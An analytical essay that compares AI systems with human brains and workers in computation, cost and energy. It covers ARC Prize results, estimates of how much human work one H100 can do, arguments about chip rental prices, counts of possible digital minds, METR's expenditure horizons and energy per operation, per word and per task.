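The best score among 1,455 teams in 2025 was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. The hardware and time limit were the same in both years, so the whole gain came from better models and better programs for running them. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on it.

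A program can match people's average speed and still take much longer on any one puzzle. The four chips work on many puzzles at once. If they divided their time among 40, each attempt would take about 40 times its average share of the time, or nearly an hour and a half, which is much longer than a person would need for one puzzle.

Nguyen and Trinh published enough detail to calculate how much computation one of their systems uses. It runs Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, all active. The four L4s produce about 490 tokens a second in total, or 62,000 tokens per grid. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP per grid. A brain performs 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP in 138 seconds, about 40 times as much. However, the system solved only 44% of the puzzles, so it does not match human performance.

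The winning programs may have used more computation per grid, but four L4s running at full 16-bit speed could perform only 6 × 10^16 FLOP in 127 seconds, less than half of the brain's total. Real programs run well below full speed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87% on the same four chips with a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has about 6 billion active parameters. Several agents independently wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another agent then revised their answers.

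At this scale, the number of tokens a model can use on each grid strongly affects its results. When Nguyen and Trinh cut off Qwen3.8-27B at 64,000 tokens, half of its attempts on public puzzles reached the limit, and only 8% of those were right. Attempts that ended on their own after 24,000 to 32,000 tokens were right 78% of the time, though the puzzles that need less thought are also easier. Raising the limit to 88,000 tokens lowered the contest score because the program ran out of time before it reached every grid.

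Better use of the same tokens helped more. Nguyen and Trinh started a long first attempt on every grid before making any second attempt, and had the model write a short program after each answer to check the rule against the examples. These changes and some further training raised the score from 27% to 44%, with most of the gain coming from how they ran the model. An estimate of H100s per puzzle therefore applies to a particular model and way of running it, and can be out of date within months.

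### What the solutions cost

Systems outside the contest can use as much computing power as their developers will pay for. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists several that scored about as well on ARC-AGI-2 by mid-2026, though developers may have tested them on different sets of puzzles.

| System | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | $3.98 |
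| Agentica | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | $6.94 |
| Code Evolution Solver | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

These prices are close to the cost of paying people to solve the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. At 2.2 minutes per puzzle, a correct answer cost at least $8, and more counting failed attempts and the tutorial.

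A price also gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips. At $2 an hour, $3.98 would rent one H100 for two hours. Doing that work in the 2.2 minutes that people took would require 54 H100s. Google charges more for Gemini than the chips cost, so the real number should be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The contest shows that about a hundredth of that hardware can be enough.

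The price of solving the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, fell quickly after o3. On its smaller setting, o3 scored 76% for $26 per puzzle. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites a later system that scored 77% for an estimated $2.56 per puzzle by having a language model write and improve short programs. ARC Prize once paid people about $5 per puzzle for the same work.

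### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games whose rules and goal players have to discover by trying things. In the human tests described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could spend up to 30 minutes on a game, and they played an average of about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes per game. A brain would perform 6 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, which moves the break-even point to 3 million tokens.

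GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games at a total cost of $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People earned about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed, so the same money would pay for more than 1,000 completed games. ARC Prize notes that most of a participant's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, and very little pays for anything comparable to a chip's work.

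The score depends strongly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. Its 99.9% score came from a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the second. Faisal reports that the updated GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar gap, scoring 100% with the second harness and 70.3% with the standard one, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

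More reasoning per move did not always raise the cost. With the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 when ARC Prize turned its reasoning off and $26,098 at the maximum setting, where it also scored much higher, probably because reasoning helped it avoid many wasted moves. At the maximum setting and with the better harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. That comparison is a little unfair to people, who had no scratch pad, but it suggests that Astra wasn't winning by trying everything.

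AI can also play these games on modest hardware, though somewhat less well. Frieder scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card.

### Human seconds and model tokens

The calculation treats the number of tokens as given, but harder puzzles take more of them. In a 2025 study described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT investigated whether the puzzles that take models more tokens also take people longer. They gave people and reasoning models many problems of seven types, including arithmetic and intuitive reasoning. They timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the chain of thought instead of measuring running time, which depends on the hardware.

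Within each type of problem, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The types also ranked in a similar order for people and models, with arithmetic the least demanding for both and ARC puzzles the most.

This makes it reasonable to use tokens as a measure of how hard a model finds a problem, but it does not show how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. A model that wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem would fit the pattern equally well, but would need ten times as many H100s to match human speed. The pattern also does not imply that people and models solve problems in the same way, because a problem that requires more steps could take both of them longer regardless of their methods.

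On the problems in *PHYSense* (2025), a collection of physics problems that an expert can shorten by applying a general principle, physicists need about 100 tokens to set out a solution, while reasoning models write about 10,000. Measured in FLOP, the physicist probably still uses more computation than the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. A brain would perform that many in two seconds, which is less time than a physicist needs to read the problem.

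The two measures differ because the physicist's 100 tokens cover only the written solution. Reading the problem, noticing a symmetry and giving up on a bad idea all happen silently. For a reasoning model, most such steps appear in the chain of thought and count towards the total. A fair comparison of tokens would need a transcript of the physicist's thoughts, but much of human thinking is not in words.

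Even the model's tokens are an incomplete record of its thinking. De Varda points out that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense despite a correct final answer, which suggests that much of the reasoning happens in the network's internal calculations. The count of 2 FLOP per parameter includes this hidden reasoning because it covers all the arithmetic for each token.

A person sees an ARC puzzle's grid at a glance, using a visual system that takes up a large part of the brain, while a language model usually receives the grid as a list of numbers. In Nguyen and Trinh's collection of artificial puzzles, which have larger grids than real ARC puzzles, a typical puzzle takes 5,749 tokens even in a compact format. Part of what looks like laborious reasoning may be the model working out which cells touch each other.

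The estimate of human computation is also crude. It counts the entire brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, for every second spent on the puzzle. But some of the brain's activity controls breathing and posture or monitors the surroundings, and some of the time is spent clicking on cells to fill in the answer. If only a tenth of the brain's computation went toward solving the puzzle, the break-even point in the one-minute example would fall from 300,000 tokens to 30,000, which is still more than the 20,000 the model used.

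### Networks built for one kind of puzzle

In 2025, two very small networks showed how little computation some ARC puzzles require. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the 100 billion in the earlier example. Each drafts the whole answer grid, then runs repeatedly on its own result to improve it, without writing a chain of thought.

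The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than GPT-4o. At 2 FLOP per parameter, one pass over a grid of 900 cells takes about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP. Even 1,000 passes would take only 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP, as much as a model with 100 billion active parameters uses for about 60 tokens. An H100 at its peak could do this computation in about a hundredth of a second.

The Tiny Recursive Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model need little compute to produce an answer because most of the computation happens during training. They start with no knowledge and learn partly from the example pairs in the puzzles they will have to solve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total cost of $252 for the Tiny Recursive Model on the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, or $2.10 per puzzle, and $201 for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 7.8% of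 the puzzles and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 2%. Hourglass solved 88% at about twice the price per puzzle.

Training can be much cheaper than this. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, and matched the other two on ARC-AGI-1. The 67 cents covered the whole set of puzzles. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had spent $40,000 to reach 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The two attempts did not use exactly the same puzzles, but their costs differed 60,000-fold, so the method almost certainly matters a great deal.

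Some puzzles can be solved without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles, so a network can do well by learning one small collection of ideas. Good results therefore don't show that human-level reasoning fits into 7 million parameters. The steep drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the three networks learned little that carries over to harder combinations of those ideas. Larger networks of this kind can do better, though they are still narrow. One with 76 million parameters, which was also trained from scratch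 and can't read a sentence, reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest, according to Faisal.

Nguyen and Trinh found a particularly clear case of narrow learning in a network with 4 billion parameters. They trained it for two days on 36,000 artificial puzzles generated by 72 short programs, and on about 1,000 real ones. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same 72 programs rose from 6% to 62%. On a sample of real ARC puzzles, it got 9 of 47 grids right before the training and 8 afterward.

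A general model uses far more computation on each puzzle partly because it runs many parameters that also serve other tasks, such as writing French or explaining chemistry. The brain has a similar overhead. It can also hold a conversation and cross a busy road, and the calculation uses an estimate for the whole brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, for a person solving an ARC puzzle.

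## How much human work one H100 can do

Little paid work consists of solving puzzles. For work in general, Epoch AI roughly estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run 7 million "digital workers" on the chips it used to serve its models, or about 15 for each H100-equivalent. The estimate covers only tasks that models could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

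### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, about 480,000, for inference. At full 8-bit speed, that many H100s would perform 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Allowing for utilisation of 5 to 30%, Epoch AI estimated about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 12% of that maximum. At 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token for GPT-5, that is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

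Epoch AI also used ChatGPT's traffic to estimate the number of tokens. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate they would have been sending about 4 billion a day by September. If each message accounts for 4,000 tokens, ChatGPT produces 16 trillion tokens a day. Customers who connect their own software to the models might add a quarter to that, for a total of 20 trillion.

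Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported about 35 trillion a day for all its models that summer, so the estimate is at least plausible. But one method relies on an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, and the other narrows the total only to within a factor of six.

### From tokens to workers

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI first estimated this from the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as the same length of human thought.

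The second conversion avoids that assumption by using software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, so an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per working day | Workers at 19 trillion tokens a day | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
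| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million | 165 |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 50 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 5 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million | 7 million | 15 |

Epoch AI combined the conversions because neither fits every kind of work. For instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest, but many more to debug code. The 90% confidence interval for the result runs from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, which is 0.8 to 600 workers per chip if the number of chips is held at 480,000.

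A "worker" here is someone who works eight hours a day, while the chips run 24 hours a day. If one chip matches fifteen workers, it does about five hours of human work every hour.

### Counting brains instead of tokens

Epoch AI compares its estimate with one from an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a brain. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so 10^25 FLOP a day matches about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and says it is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

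The printed figures give a much smaller gap, a factor of 60 (7 million divided by 116,000). Even this overstates the gap, because it compares people working eight hours a day with brains running for 24. A brain performs 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, so the same chips could supply 350,000 eight-hour days of brain time, a twentieth of the 7 million.

By this count, one H100 equals 0.7 of a person working eight hours a day, or a quarter of a brain running continuously. The common claim that one H100 equals one brain uses the chip's peak speed, but these chips achieve about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice.

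The remaining twentyfold gap exists because the token method covers only tasks that a model can complete, while the brain method also includes tasks that no model can do, however many tokens it uses. The token method divides the available computation by the amount a model needs for the tasks it can complete. On the METR tasks, GPT-5 used between a seventh and a seventieth of the computation that a brain performs in the same working time. The brain method counts a whole brain's computation for each worker and assumes the right software.

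The token method is therefore better for estimating how much of today's automatable work a chip can do. We can't use it to estimate how many chips would replace a whole profession, because if an engineer spends half the day on tasks that models can't do, more chips won't get those tasks done.

### Newer figures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power in December 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, divided roughly evenly between inference and research. That leaves about 870,000 for inference. If each does the work of 15 people, together they would do the work of about 13 million.

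But the rate of 15 also depends on how much text a model has to process at once. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, equal to about 8 million H100s, could run Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, because each new token requires reading much more from memory.

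If Kimi K2.6 needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for the METR tasks, one H100-equivalent could do the work of 8 to 80 people with the shorter inputs and 0.7 to 7 with the longer ones. Agents that work on large programs often have long inputs, so the lower range may be more realistic for software engineering.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimated an H100's output from prices instead of tokens. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did the work of 13 human hours, or roughly $6 per hour of work. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100. Milkweed concluded that half an hour of chip time equals one hour of expert labour, so a chip running 24 hours a day does the work of six people working eight hours each.

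This rate is less than half of Epoch AI's, and it depends heavily on the assumed rent. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, $6 would pay for three hours of chip time, and one chip would do the work of one person. Because token prices include a mark-up, the true rate is higher than these estimates by an unknown amount.

### The world's supply of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million were probably running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI counts chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

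The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales of computing power were growing about 2.5-fold a year. The Google chips that Broadcom supplied added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. If sales for all of 2026 follow the trend, the world total will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

If the 16 million chips running at the end of 2025 had done nothing but inference, they could have done the work of 230 million people at Epoch AI's rate, about 100 million at Milkweed's, or 12 million by the brain count. Milkweed estimates that the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers. Even if models could do everything those workers do, which none of these rates assumes, the chips might have covered between about 1% and a quarter of the work.

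### Renting a chip at an engineer's salary

Arguments about chip prices sometimes assume that one chip does one person's job. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, imagined a human-level software engineer that runs on one H100-equivalent. He argued that at current salaries such a chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, or about $29 an hour, which is 15 times the market price of $1.90 an hour.

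Patel assumes, without deriving it, that one chip can do the work of one engineer. Software running at human speed without a break would work more than four times an employee's hours, which would justify a higher rent for the chip. If the software needed ten chips to do one engineer's work, each chip would be worth a tenth as much.

One reader objected that Patel's essay "conflates value with price". A chip might produce $250,000 worth of work, but its rent depends on who keeps the gain. If several companies offer equally good AI engineers, they have to undercut each other, and most of the benefit goes to their customers. Another reader pointed out that an American engineer's salary reflects the cost of living and limits on immigration, neither of which affects a chip.

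Current rental prices support the objection. At Epoch AI's rate of 15 workers per chip and $250,000 per worker, an H100 would already do work worth $3.7 million a year, yet it rents for about $17,000 a year. Part of the gap exists because current models can do only some of an engineer's tasks. But rents would already be far higher if they followed the wages for the hours of work a chip can replace.

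Patel considered the worry that millions of AI engineers might make each one less valuable, and compared it to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Economists generally think that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because newcomers also create demand and allow people to specialise. Patel was unsure whether this would hold for such a large and sudden increase in workers. His readers added that AI workers, unlike immigrants, buy nothing, and that a company can copy one instantly.

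Patel's argument from scarcity is stronger. He expects the supply of computing power to grow only about threefold a year: 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories and 1.8-fold from capacity that chip makers divert from other devices. That last source will soon run out. Buyers who can earn more from a chip will then bid up its price, and Google reportedly already pays SpaceX about twice the market rate for a large block of chips. In this argument, the engineer's salary is the most a buyer would pay, and the actual rent could be anywhere below that.

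In *Dylan Patel* (August 2026), Patel discussed the same question with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who is not related to him. Dylan Patel said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, which cost $10 to $15 million. OpenAI had about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, Anthropic earned up to $55,000 a year per H100-equivalent and paid $11,000 to $16,000 for it. Newer chips do more per watt, so the true amounts are probably lower. Even the most successful seller of AI work thus earned about a fifth of Patel's $250,000 per chip, and the chip's owner received only a fraction of that. Dylan Patel thought customers gained more than either Anthropic or the chips' owners.

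Patel also suggested in the interview that a gigawatt could support about a million white-collar workers, which is again close to one per H100-equivalent. He put OpenAI's current AI workforce at about 10 million and expected it to grow tenfold a year. Computing power at the leading companies grows four- to fivefold a year, and the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If he is right about the fall in computation needed, the number of workers per H100 triples every year for the same quality of work, so any figure for it soon goes out of date.

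### Counting digital minds

Shiller estimated how many "digital minds" the world might run in the coming decades. These are AI systems with enough human-like traits, such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, that people might reasonably ask whether they deserve moral consideration. One of Shiller's two methods multiplies the world's future computing power by the share that goes to such systems, then divides the result by the FLOP/s that one mind needs.

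The estimated number of digital minds depends heavily on how much compute each one is assumed to need. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips have a combined peak of 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030, and 0.01% of it goes to digital minds. If each mind needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough for 62,000 minds. Shiller's headline figure is 44 million because it assumes each mind needs only as much compute as Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. With 7 billion parameters, that model needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate 100 tokens a second.

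Shiller prefers language models as a guide because future AI systems are unlikely to copy the brain, and because small models keep improving. But Llama 2 7B is not a digital mind by Shiller's definition, and nobody has shown that a system of its size could become one. Shiller also estimates that Llama 3 405B requires 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the brain estimate. This appears to be a slip, because 100 tokens a second at 2 FLOP per parameter per token would require about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth as much.

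The other method estimates how many digital minds people will want as virtual friends, assistants or employees. The median estimate for 2030 is 4.8 million, from which Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, meeting that demand would take 0.8% of the world's computing power, rising to 3.4% by 2035 as the median grows to 250 million minds. Those shares are feasible but well above the 0.001 to 0.1% that Shiller considers most likely, so the conclusion still holds with this larger requirement per mind, but by a much smaller margin.

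### Small budgets and large ones

All these rates are calculated as if doubling the number of chips doubles the work done. In July 2026 METR published a measure that tests this assumption. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it would make as much progress on a problem as people would. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. To estimate what progress costs, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. It also had a language model estimate the work behind the other entries. METR arrived at about 16 hours of work for each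 1% gain, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster over its whole run. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster.

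METR's explanation is that agents quickly find the improvements they are capable of finding, mostly by adjusting settings, and then find little else. Running the same agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it can find only the same improvements. People are slower at first but can find a wider range of ideas. In earlier tests on other research tasks, RE-Bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025, agents also led at first and people later overtook them.

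The exact horizons are uncertain, mainly because METR had to guess how much it costs humans to make progress in the contest. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% gain cost $1,000 of labour, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest's target. But a better set-up might have made the agents cheaper, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

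Tokens are also an incomplete measure of research work. Each agent had 32 H100s for experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of their records, and one said they were limited by ideas rather than compute. Estimates such as Epoch AI's include the chips that do an AI researcher's thinking but not those that run its experiments.

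Ord points out that AI agents could become more expensive relative to human labour even as their abilities improve, if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

METR's comparison also leaves out people who work with agents, which is how many companies use them. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. At the rates for the METR tasks, that would equal 0.6 to 6 extra engineers per person. METR cites surveys, its own and Anthropic's, in which people believed AI made them two to four times as productive, equivalent to one to three extra workers each. The two ranges overlap, but METR warns against relying on such self-reports.

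METR expects that agents' progress will eventually no longer tail off earlier than people's. The two curves would then no longer cross, and there would be no expenditure horizon. For this kind of research, it would make sense to quote a price per 1% gain for agents, as METR now does for people.

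## Energy used by brains and by AI models

An H100 may do the work of several people, but at full power it uses as much energy as 35 brains. Whether the chip or the brain is more efficient depends on whether energy is measured per operation, per word or per task. The brain probably uses less energy per operation. A model can use much less energy per word than a person or much more, depending largely on how many users share the chip. Per task, models compare well with people when they give short answers but are far less efficient when they reason at great length.

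### Energy per operation

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, while an H100 at its dense 16-bit peak performs 1.4 × 10^12. On these figures, the brain is 35 times as energy-efficient, but this ratio depends on every input. The table shows how it changes as each assumption changes separately.

| Assumption | Brain's lead in FLOP per joule |
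|---|---|
| Central case | 35 |
| Matching the brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.35 (the H100 leads) |
| Matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s | 3,500 |
| The brain uses 10 watts | 70 |
| The H100 runs at 8-bit precision | 18 |
| The rest of the data centre counts too | 60 |

The last row uses a ratio from Google's data centres. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that for every joule the AI chips used, the rest of the system used another 0.72 joules. Carlsmith's range for the brain affects the comparison far more than any other choice, and at the bottom of that range the H100 is about three times as efficient as the brain.

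*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than AI hardware, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times. The paper's own inputs give a slightly larger gap of 50 to 5,000 times, since it assumes 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule for the brain and 10^12 for AI hardware in real use. Its range for the brain starts at Carlsmith's central estimate, so it leaves out the lower half of his range, where the brain's advantage shrinks until AI hardware becomes more efficient.

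Newer chips come closer to the brain's energy efficiency, partly by using numbers with fewer bits. According to the same paper, NVIDIA's Rubin chip reaches about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, half the central estimate for the brain. That figure is a peak for sparse computation, and it uses half the 8 bits that Carlsmith guessed the signal at a synapse needs.

A simpler count gives the brain a smaller lead. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) counted one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allows up to 100. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion of these operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded that figure. If the trend in chip efficiency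 continues, the gap could disappear within a decade.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 2023 post about a debate on this subject, objected to all such comparisons. A chip's FLOP/s measure how fast it visibly takes in pairs of numbers and returns their sums or products. Operations at synapses are internal, and their number can't be determined from a person's performance. Asked to multiply two long numbers, a person might take two minutes, or about 0.008 FLOP/s. At 20 watts that is 2,500 joules per operation, more than 10^15 times what an H100 uses. This figure is as valid as the 35-fold lead for the brain, but both are nearly useless for judging which thinks more efficiently, a problem that measuring useful output avoids.

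### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, or 6 joules per word. The figure ranges from 4 joules for fast speech (300 words a minute) to 12 for slow speech (100 words a minute). Published measurements of 12 language models on H100s and newer NVIDIA chips showed clearly lower energy use per word. The comparison slightly favoured people, because it assumed two tokens per word, while English text averages about 1.3.

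The models' lead depends on batching, in which a chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for many requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

(m × b + k) ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the parameters, and m is the extra energy for each request. As the batch grows, the energy per token approaches m.

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 serving a single user takes 21 milliseconds per token. It typically draws about a third of its rated power while generating text, so each token takes 5 joules and each word almost 7, about the same as human speech. With 100 users, a word takes only 0.2 joules even at full power, a thirtieth of what a speaker uses.

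Energy use in measured systems varies by a similar amount. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a system with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips used 30 joules per token, or about 40 joules per word, while solving mathematics problems. The GPU used only 59% of that energy, and the CPU used 24%. Such high energy use suggests that few requests were sharing the hardware.

Commercial chatbots appear to use roughly as much energy per word as human speech. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. A short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), or 1,220 joules. Such an answer has 250 to 500 tokens, so it uses 3 to 7 joules per word. The models in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison used less energy per word, probably because they were open models running in efficient batches and the measurements covered only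 the GPU.

Speech is an imperfect measure of how much a brain does. People think faster than they talk, and at the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumed for thought, each word would take only 3 joules. The brain also sees, hears and controls the body while a person talks. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy for these functions because a person can't switch them off to save power. That is reasonable for measuring the energy it takes to have a person speak, but less so for measuring how efficiently the brain handles language.

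Reasoning models use more energy per word of their answers because most of what they write never reaches the user. A speaker uses about 6 joules per word, so at 0.2 joules per word, a model can write about 30 words in total for each word of its answer before it uses more energy than the speaker. On the physics problems described earlier, reasoning models wrote about 100 times as many tokens as a physicist's solution contained, so each word of the solution would take about 20 joules. But the 6 joules for a spoken word don't include the energy the physicist used while thinking silently. Comparing the energy used for a whole task avoids having to decide which words to count.

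### Energy per task

Google has published the most detailed measurement from a working service. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. That is 864 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. A person could speak about 140 words in that time, but would write far fewer. Gemini probably used less energy on any answer of a few hundred words than a person's brain would have.

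To get its median energy per prompt, Google calculated the average for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A long or difficult request to a larger model can use far more energy without changing the median.

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, so the comparison would have had the opposite result a year earlier. The decline implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, as much energy as a brain uses in 24 minutes. Better models account for a 23-fold reduction and busier machines for another 1.4-fold. The reduction partly reflects the use of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, so the answers in the two years came from different systems.

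Bahi's figures cover longer tasks:

| Task | Energy (range) | Time a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days |

A developer's brain uses 160 Wh in an eight-hour day, so the coding agents use about 13 times as much energy as the brain of the developer directing them. They would be more energy-efficient than the brain only if they did more than about 13 days of the developer's work in that day. A single task has to save the developer 7.5 hours to break even on energy.

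The evidence is weaker further down the table. Five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8, but the figure for reasoning relies almost entirely on one modelling study, and the figures for coding agents come from the logs of two people. Agents reread a growing record of their work at every step, and no company has disclosed how much energy this rereading takes. In one of the two analyses, the guesses ranged from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read new text, and this accounts for most of the range in its estimate.

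Reasoning takes more energy mainly because the model writes more. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares ordinary queries, which have a median of 300 output tokens, to reasoning queries of 5,000, and estimates that energy use rises roughly in proportion to output length.

Long answers can take even more energy on a busy server. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured 86 open models on fully loaded hardware. Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised its energy use about 3.7-fold on average, and tokens late in a long answer took 2 to 5 times as much energy as early ones. A long chain of reasoning fills memory that other requests could use, so the chip works on fewer requests at once. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, by contrast, the energy per token was almost the same with reasoning on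 or off, as one would expect from a system that already handled few requests at once.

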